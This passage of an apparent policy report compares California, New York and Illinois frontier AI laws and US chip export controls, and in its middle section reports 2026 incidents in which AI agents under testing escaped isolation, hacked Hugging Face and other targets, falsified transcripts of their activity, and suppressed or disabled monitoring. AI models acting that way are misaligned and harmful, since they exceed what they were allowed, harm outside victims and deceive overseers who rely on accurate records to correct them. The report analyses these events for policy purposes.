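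Newsom responded in September 2026 with an executive order that revived parts of the vetoed bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order told agencies to implement two new auditing laws faster. SB 813 lets the state recognise organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, starting in 2029. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that neither law requires developers to submit to an audit.

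The recommendations that followed in November go much further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), "the state, not companies themselves" should set baseline standards. Companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A year earlier, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had criticised SB 53 for lacking emergency powers.

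These proposals amount to an official admission that companies set the standards under SB 53. If California enacts them, the second premise of the codification argument will no longer hold there.

### Who did what

Wiener and the three sponsoring groups initiated the law, and Newsom shaped it by vetoing the first attempt and appointing the working group. Developers had started the practice of publishing frameworks, and Anthropic campaigned for this bill, but no developer sponsored it.

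Legislators and academics chose the subjects that a framework must cover and devised many of the reporting and whistleblower rules, while business lobbying helped remove the provisions furthest from company practice. Each developer then writes its own framework, including the thresholds and protections in it. Explaining the split by who wrote the safeguards therefore still works for those thresholds and protections, but not for the duties to report to the state or protect whistleblowers.

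SB 53 makes the safeguards legally binding, unless federal law overrides it. Developers implement most of them, and the Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews the developers' incident reports.

Only the Attorney General can seek fines under the law. This is stronger enforcement than in Anthropic's 2023 policy or the Seoul commitments. But because the law doesn't require audits, the Attorney General has to learn of a breach from developers' disclosures, members of the public or employees willing to come forward.

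## What did New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law add?

New York and Illinois have followed California with their own frontier AI laws. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started as a much stricter bill than California's SB 53 and ended up nearly a copy of it, but it adds a permanent regulator. Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits, which legislators in California and New York had proposed and then dropped.

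### Three versions of the RAISE Act

State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the New York bill. When it passed, the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* used OpenAI's safety testing to argue for regulating developers, citing the company's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

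New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it in the new year. Ha (2025) reported in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* that she signed the original bill, so the June and December versions have the same text. Hochul signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

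An earlier draft from the New York State Senate was stricter than either. The table compares it with the Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that passed, and the Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Subject | Earlier draft, 2025 | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Same | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
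| Unsafe models | No release if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Same | No ban |
| Independent audits | Yearly | None | None |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | Same | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

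Legislators removed the audits and the employee protections from the RAISE Act before the June vote, so neither was lost in Hochul's later negotiations. Two law firms' summaries, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, wrongly list audits among the duties in the law she first signed.

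The ban on unsafe releases lasted until the 2026 amendments. A company could not change it by rewriting its own safety protocol, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to enforce it with an injunction. The amended act instead requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and its section on violations provides only for fines.

The new revenue test also exempts some developers from some of the act's duties. Suppose a start-up has spent $300 million training frontier models and earned $50 million last year. It would have had every duty in the act under the 2025 text, but under the amended text, as under SB 53, it has only the basic reporting duties and faces no fines for failing to meet them.

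New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline, which is shorter than California's, but the amended act covers fewer incidents than its sponsors wanted. The 2025 text covered the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of controls, or a model acting on its own, as long as the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act uses California's narrower definition, which mostly requires actual harm.

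### Who pressed for the changes

Hochul had the most direct influence on the final text. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". Ha reports that she proposed scaling the bill back after lobbying by the technology industry. She reportedly wanted a flat maximum fine of $1 million, so the $3 million for repeat violations looks like a concession to the legislature.

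OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the bill for a year and came out in support a month after Hochul signed it, according to the Taiwanese news report *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). By then lawmakers had agreed to replace the parts that went furthest beyond company practice. In October 2026, representatives of the same four companies told a New York City Council hearing that they could not commit to automatically blocking the release of a model that failed independent safety tests. The ban would have come close to requiring them to block such releases.

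Critics outside the industry also objected to the ban. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argued that the Attorney General would have extraordinary discretion to decide which risks were unreasonable.

The final act's 72-hour reporting requirement came from the sponsors' bill, not from the governor or the companies, although Hochul's memo presented it as something she had negotiated. Hochul did add the new oversight office, which the trade group Tech:NYC (2026) welcomed as providing a "clear, consistent framework".

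Most of the rest of the RAISE Act came from California. Cooley found that New York had copied SB 53's framework requirements and its definition of catastrophic risk, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The business lobbying that had weakened SB 53 therefore also shaped New York's law.

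### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores's bill made him a target when he ran for a Manhattan seat in the US House of Representatives in 2026. Leading the Future, a political committee whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, had spent $7.6 million against him by mid-June (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). The committee said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead.

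Other AI money supported Bores, the bill's sponsor. Political groups that Anthropic partly funded spent more than $10 million on his behalf, and Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor, pledged another $3.5 million. Anthropic therefore helped pay for Bores's defence, even if it had earlier lobbied against his bill.

Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher on 23 June. Lasher led 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

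Bores's defeat is hard to credit to Leading the Future. The groups backing Bores outspent it, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that a committee backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million promoting Lasher. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also warned against reading the defeat as a simple victory for AI money. Nationally, the two sides' spending was fairly even. Fortune (2026) put spending on the year's elections by late June at nearly $28 million from "pro-safety" committees and $22 million from "pro-innovation" ones.

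The primary came three months after Hochul signed the amendments, so its result could not affect the act. Bores feared the spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI, but it did not stop Illinois's governor from signing SB 315 the month after the primary. Leading figures in the industry paid for both sides of the fight over the act, which makes it harder to treat "developers" as one actor.

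### New York's oversight office

New York placed its new regulator, the Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust office (DIGIT), in the Department of Financial Services, which already handles reports of cyber incidents at financial companies. California's reports go to an emergency office without comparable power to make rules.

Large developers must file a statement with DIGIT that gives their corporate names, New York addresses, major owners and points of contact, and renew it at least every two years. They also pay a levy to cover the cost of running the scheme. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement and payment. DIGIT publishes a list of the developers that have filed.

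The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file, on top of any levy it owes. A year's delay would cost $365,000, or about 0.07% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. The Attorney General can also seek the act's larger fines.

DIGIT's rule-making power matters more to who writes AI safeguards. The office can write rules to implement the act and can consider new reporting duties, such as requiring companies to send it their frameworks or more information after an incident. A public body can therefore add to the law without going back to the legislature. But the additions the act describes all concern disclosure. The act does not expressly let DIGIT decide which capabilities are too dangerous or which tests a model has to pass.

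The office is still small. Its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, joined as deputy director in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Registration opened on 10 November. New York is also setting up a research centre at the state university in Binghamton, with $55 million in funding according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The centre is to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review company frameworks. That could give the state some of the outside scrutiny it lost with the audits, though the act does not require developers to give the centre access to their models.

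The Attorney General's office announced its own AI unit in November. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and help enforce laws on chatbots' responses to suicidal users, chatbot features that may harm children, and sexual images made with AI. The same New York officials will therefore enforce both catastrophic-risk and present-harm safeguards.

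### Illinois and the return of audits

SB 315 is broadly similar to the California and New York laws and takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

Compulsory audits had already been dropped from the EU's AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act during drafting, and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required them.

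*Regulating the Frontier*, AEI's comparison of the three states, favours mandated transparency. Audits go further because an outsider checks whether a company's disclosures are true. The standard the auditor applies determines whether developers still write their own safeguards.

Under an abandoned draft of New York's RAISE Act, an auditor would have checked whether the developer complied with the act itself, a vague standard but one written by legislators. It included a duty to prevent unreasonable risks and a ban on releasing a model that created one. The auditor would have seen unredacted records, listed any violations and signed a report, which the developer would have had to publish with limited redactions.

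If an auditor checked a company against its own framework, the company would still write most of the standard it had to meet. An auditor with access to internal records could discover that the company had skipped a promised test, which a reader of its public reports probably could not. But audits could also add to the incentive companies already have under SB 53 to write vague frameworks.

New York City's law on hiring software specifies what auditors must calculate but sets no pass mark. A frontier developer's framework can include one, but the developer sets it.

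Auditors might still gain some influence over the content of safeguards. The New York draft directed them to follow "best practices", and if auditors came to expect certain tests or records, developers would have a reason to provide those. That would give a new profession, rather than the state, some role in writing safeguards.

The effect on enforcement is clearer, because a yearly audit provides the regular outside check that California's Attorney General lacks. The audit is less independent if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as the New York draft would have allowed. Illinois will also need enough qualified auditors by 2028, a year before California's register of AI auditors is due to start. Auditors can report violations, but the state still has to impose any penalties.

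### The five roles in New York and Illinois

| Role | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Initiator | Gounardes and Bores | State legislators, after California and New York had acted |
| Author of the content | Legislators and the governor, largely using California's text; developers write their own frameworks | Legislators, who added audits to a similar model; developers write their own frameworks |
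| Source of binding force | State law | State law |
| Implementer | Developers | Developers, with independent auditors |
| Enforcer | Attorney General, with DIGIT policing registration | The state, which can draw on the audits |

New York's act gives some support to the authorship reading of the split. The sponsors wrote a limit on what companies could release, but the final act instead requires companies to follow frameworks they write themselves. In the amended text, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice. New York's additions to the California model mostly concern how quickly companies report and to whom.

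The Illinois law is stronger evidence against that reading. Its independent audits go beyond anything the companies promised at Seoul, and they became law after legislators in two larger states had dropped them. The audit requirement is a substantial duty that originated with government, even though auditors still check a document the developer wrote.

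## Did the public rules work when AI agents broke out of tests in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped and hacked another company. Agents are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026).

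SB 53 had been in force since January, and EU duties on systemic risk had applied for almost a year, so the incidents tested both. OpenAI reported its hack to the EU's AI Office, but California officials said SB 53 did not require a report. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later sued OpenAI under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

### What the agents did

OpenAI's agents reached the internet during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents were involved and about 700 joined the attack, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, a commentary from the legal research organisation LawAI. The agents got round controls meant to isolate them from the internet and each other, and some falsified transcripts of their activity. An internal model that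 OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible.

The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

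Anthropic's Claude model also reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations, according to *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (Stanciuc, 2026).

OpenAI's agents had other targets besides Hugging Face. In May they had flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. An Australian government health portal was breached in June. OpenAI told California investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to the state's complaint.

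### Why SB 53 did not require a report

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines in four ways. The Hugging Face break-in came close to meeting some of those definitions.

| What developers must report | How the break-in compares |
|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them, if it causes death or bodily injury | No known death or injury |
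| Harm from a catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | The law lists autonomous cyberattacks as a possible cause, but the known damage was far smaller |
| Loss of control over a model, if it causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no known death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Some agents falsified transcripts, but whether this showed enough added risk is a matter of judgement |

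The deception clause offers the best argument that OpenAI had to report. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, not deception. Agents that can attack a company while hiding their activity also arguably show a higher risk of catastrophe, but LawAI points out that a developer cannot make this judgement with confidence.

A later disclosure may fit the deception clause better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Those agents were doing work inside the company rather than taking a test, but the clause would still apply only if their behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

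The reporting duty also covers only "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Public information does not show whether OpenAI's internal model passed that threshold. As training methods improve, a developer could build an equally dangerous model with less compute and have no duty to report what the model does.

California might have learned little even from a compulsory report. A developer must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, state whether it involved internal use, and provide a "short and plain" description. SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

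The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, but both New York and California narrowed their definitions after industry lobbying. The gap therefore came more from political compromise than from legislators' failure to imagine such an incident.

### Proposals to close the gap

Senator Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, told Pho that Governor Newsom should not have vetoed SB 1047. But that bill's shutdown requirement would have helped only if someone had noticed the problem. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from the victim, so better monitoring would have mattered at least as much.

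In August, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident. Constantin reports that it covered "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face attack but apparently not an attack on the developer's own systems. California alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company.

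LawAI proposes a broader definition based on events that a developer can observe. Developers would have to report a model's escape from their controls, an autonomous cyberattack or the theft of unreleased weights, even if no one was harmed. They would also have to report near misses. The Office of Emergency Services could add new categories by regulation, compel records and testimony, and examine the systems involved.

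Newsom's September executive order told state agencies to recommend an updated definition that covers loss-of-control incidents like this one. The state has started the revision, and OpenAI and outside lawyers at LawAI are competing to influence the wording. If California adopts OpenAI's version, that would support the view that developers write the content of catastrophic-risk safeguards, while adopting LawAI's version would count against it.

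### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In September, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times in 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with the law. In it, the company said it would assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assign a risk tier from one to three in each category. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing risk tiers for any of them.

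OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach to serious risks. It said the newer document explained how its practices aligned with particular regulations. The company had reported the highest level of cyber risk for Astra.

This reply is stronger for cyber risk than for loss of control. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI may have done the work internally, but a promise to assign a tier is specific enough for outsiders to notice when no tier appears. The dispute may depend on whether OpenAI had promised to publish the tiers or only to assign them.

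A watchdog had already accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in February, when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed that claim too, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). OpenAI would be fined at most $3 million for three violations.

The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Forlini that companies can choose their rules but then have to follow them. OpenAI may not have devised all of its rules alone, though, because the four categories in its new framework match the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice requires companies to cover. If OpenAI added loss of control to satisfy the EU, then California would be enforcing a promise that European rules helped shape.

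### What the EU rules required

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but its duty to do so was not entirely clear. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents". Legislators had defined that term for AI systems with particular uses, and did not adapt it when they added the chapter on general-purpose models.

LawAI concludes that serious harm to property is the only harm in that definition that could plausibly apply to the attack. Since "property" appears to mean physical objects here, a literal reading would not require a report.

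The Commission had tried to fix this in its guidelines, which add serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. Their examples include a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, which suggests that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code of Practice also covers breaches that a signatory's model contributes to, directly or indirectly. Neither document binds the courts, but only the Commission enforces these rules, and OpenAI had signed the Code.

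The wording that best fitted the incident came from Commission officials and the Code's independent drafters, not from the legislation. Unlike California, the EU therefore had a reporting rule for cyberattacks that cause no physical harm.

OpenAI could also have disputed the duty because the AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and the internal model behind most of the attack was not intended for release. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released that model on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement probably brought the whole incident within the rules, including the internal model's part.

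A similar attack by unreleased models alone might therefore go unreported. According to LawAI, the company never told the AI Office about RubyGems and has not disclosed whether it reported the Australian breach. The AI Office learned about the best-known case, but the rules did not ensure that it learned about every similar one.

### The dispute over research

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their incidents, including whether the agents had breached any organisations based in the EU.

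Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson said only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had not announced a formal investigation by 6 December.

The companies may be able to rely on the AI Act's research exemption. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked in October whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts doubted that the Act applied, because both companies' incidents had happened during testing.

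There are two arguments for a narrower exemption. The Act requires developers to attack their most capable models to find weaknesses, so it would be odd if such testing fell entirely outside its rules. Some legal writers also argue that a developer that plans to sell a model in the EU must comply from the start of the model's development, and that only enforcement has to wait until release. Both arguments apply better to GPT-5.6 Sol than to a model that OpenAI never planned to sell.

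Testing can be the most dangerous stage. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes protections from models during experiments. The EU would have strong powers over released models, but a broad research exemption would leave it with much weaker powers over these experiments.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta's office already had a binding agreement with OpenAI. The office required security commitments when it cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item based on Politico's reporting, adds that Bonta was also watching whether AI companies followed state laws on consumer protection, privacy and data security. He opened an investigation in September, sent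 OpenAI a subpoena at the end of that month and sued on 16 November.

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Its opening argument does not mention SB 53 either.

Bonta makes two main claims. He says OpenAI misled people by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. He also says its unsafe testing is a public nuisance because it endangers people. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

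The state could still, in principle, use a violation of SB 53 to support its case, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. But the claim that OpenAI misled the public does not depend on SB 53, because the company's voluntary statements about safety can have legal consequences under ordinary consumer law if they were false.

The older laws also offer different remedies. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so one defendant would have to commit 400 violations to owe as much as a single maximum fine under SB 53. More importantly, Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them.

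He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The company allegedly refused to give details of every incident it knew about. These allegations support LawAI's argument that California needs investigative powers designed for AI incidents.

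OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General.

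Other companies' incidents make it harder to attribute the attack to one company's culture, but they don't rebut the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own precautions. METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them.

The nuisance claim may be harder to prove than the claim about misleading statements. The state can use company records to show what OpenAI promised and knew. To prove a nuisance, it has to persuade a court that risky experiments interfere with rights shared by the public, even though most of the harm it fears has not happened.

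### Old laws and a new kind of risk

On 12 November, a coalition of online safety and consumer organisations also sued five leading AI companies to stop them developing more advanced models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They demand much more than Bonta, who wants OpenAI to make its work safer rather than stop it.

State attorneys general had mostly confronted OpenAI over present harm. In October, eight of them filed coordinated lawsuits centred on harm to chatbot users. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these lawsuits with earlier claims against Meta. Bonta's case applies similar enforcement to catastrophic risk. His complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", but he also seeks a remedy for attacks that have already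 happened.

The Hugging Face attack is hard to place on either side of the split. The agents' escape was the kind of event that catastrophic-risk safeguards are meant to prevent, but the damage was limited and the victim was identifiable. California's specialised law, SB 53, did not require a report because the harm was too small. Consumer and nuisance law have no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, so Bonta could act on a warning sign that SB 53 did not cover.

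The case therefore weakens the idea that developers alone deal with catastrophic risk, and especially the idea that they alone enforce safeguards. It is weaker evidence about who writes the safeguards, because the claim about misleading statements would mainly enforce assurances that OpenAI chose to give. It would be stronger evidence on that point if a judge ordered specific controls on how OpenAI isolates and monitors its agents. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or what it would have to change.

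## Do chip export controls count as a catastrophic-risk safeguard?

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, eleven months before Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips, so restricting their export gives a government some control over who can build one. If these restrictions are a safeguard against catastrophe, a state acted before any developer had published a safety framework.

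Chip export controls were part of a US contest with China, and US officials rarely described them as AI safety measures. The controls could have made a catastrophe less likely whatever the officials intended, so they are worth judging separately by their stated purpose and by their results.

### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of restricted products and decides who may export them. It set out the basic system in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022):

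- **Performance thresholds** determine which chips, and which computers containing them, are restricted.
- **Licences** are compulsory for exporting those products to China. The bureau reviews most applications under a "presumption of denial", so it normally refuses them.
- **End-use rules** restrict other products if the buyer wants them for a particular purpose, such as building a supercomputer in China.
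- **Foreign-product rules** extend the controls to chips made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. This matters because factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the advanced chips that American companies design.

The bureau revised the thresholds a year later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They rest on two calculations:

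total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

A data-centre chip falls into the most restricted category if its total processing performance is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. The second threshold covers smaller chips that a buyer could combine into an equally powerful system. For a weaker category of chips, the exporter can notify the bureau 25 days ahead instead of applying for a licence.

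Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, publishes the figures needed to apply the test:

| Nvidia chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | Total processing performance | Under the 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | Most restricted |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | Not covered |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | Most restricted |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | Most restricted |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China. Its total processing performance is just under 2,400, the threshold at which a chip with its performance density of about 2.9 would enter the weaker export-control category.

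### From the first rule to the diffusion rule

The 2022 thresholds depended partly on how fast chips could exchange data. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800, an A100 with slower connections. The 2023 revision dropped the connection test because chips below the old limits were still useful for training AI with military applications. It also extended the controls to more countries, to stop chips from reaching China through them, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated.

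In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its chip export controls to the whole world with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. It kept the ban on exports to adversaries such as China and Russia, capped exports to about 120 countries and exempted 18 allies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025). Some governments could have doubled their caps, to as many as 100,000 advanced chips, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The regulatory text, the bureau's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also let exporters use a simpler procedure to send a single buyer chips with a combined processing performance of up to 26.9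 million a year, or about 1,700 H200s.

The diffusion rule was also the first to restrict AI models themselves. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models and had to store some of those weights in secure facilities abroad. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the restriction excluded open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

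Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The industry and several allied governments had protested against the rule.

### Sales permissions and new restrictions

The administration then changed direction several times. It restricted the H20 in April 2025 but agreed to license it in July. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. A January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of denial for H200-class chips with conditional, case-by-case review, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of when to release open-weight models.

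The government also used export law against a developer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a letter that required a licence before any foreign person could receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The company could not sort users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the affected models for everyone. The letter in effect took frontier models off the market, which neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act gives public authorities the power to do. But the letter restricted access by nationality rather than by likelihood of misuse.

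The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its main changes:

- Exporters need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will rent large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.
- They also need one for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a risk of diversion.
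- Most of the diffusion rule is formally gone, including its restrictions on model weights.

Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

"Large" means a total processing performance above 12 million, or about 760 H200s. At 16 bits per operation, this is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. If training uses 40% of that capacity, a year's work comes to:

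0.4 × (7.5 × 10^17) × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

This is just under the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and less than a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The limit would therefore make it hard for a Chinese company to train a frontier model on rented chips without a licence, but would leave the company plenty of capacity to run existing models.

### What the rules were for

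Officials issued the 2022 rule out of concern about China's "military modernization, including the development of weapons of mass destruction", and human rights abuses. They wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. They described AI as one of several uses for powerful chips.

When officials revised the controls in 2023, they linked AI more directly to mass harm. They said advanced AI models could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. The danger they described was still a government using AI as a military tool.

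The diffusion rule came closest to the concerns in company safety frameworks. It cited an intelligence assessment that AI could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction" and support powerful cyberattacks. Officials gave the example of a model that offers protocols and troubleshooting to someone making a chemical or biological weapon. The assessment did not list loss of human control over AI as a risk.

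The November 2026 rule has the narrower aim of stopping companies from renting computing power they could not legally buy, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The announcement cites threats to national security but, despite its title, no danger from superintelligence. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule, saying it would help protect "America's lead in the AI race".

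The controls partly qualify as a catastrophic-risk safeguard, judging by their stated purpose. AI-aided weapons of mass destruction are a catastrophic risk, and the 2023 and 2025 rules name them. The controls also count as a safeguard against present harms, because they are meant to limit surveillance of citizens. But the government abandoned the rule that dealt most directly with dangerous models before anyone had to comply with it.

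### Non-proliferation or rivalry?

People who count the controls as a safeguard can compare them to limits on nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who called the 2022 and 2023 rules the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for AI chips. If only a few companies can train the most powerful models, governments have fewer companies to supervise, and there are fewer places from which a dangerous model could escape or be stolen. Limiting the supply of chips would have the same effect whether or not officials had AI safety in mind.

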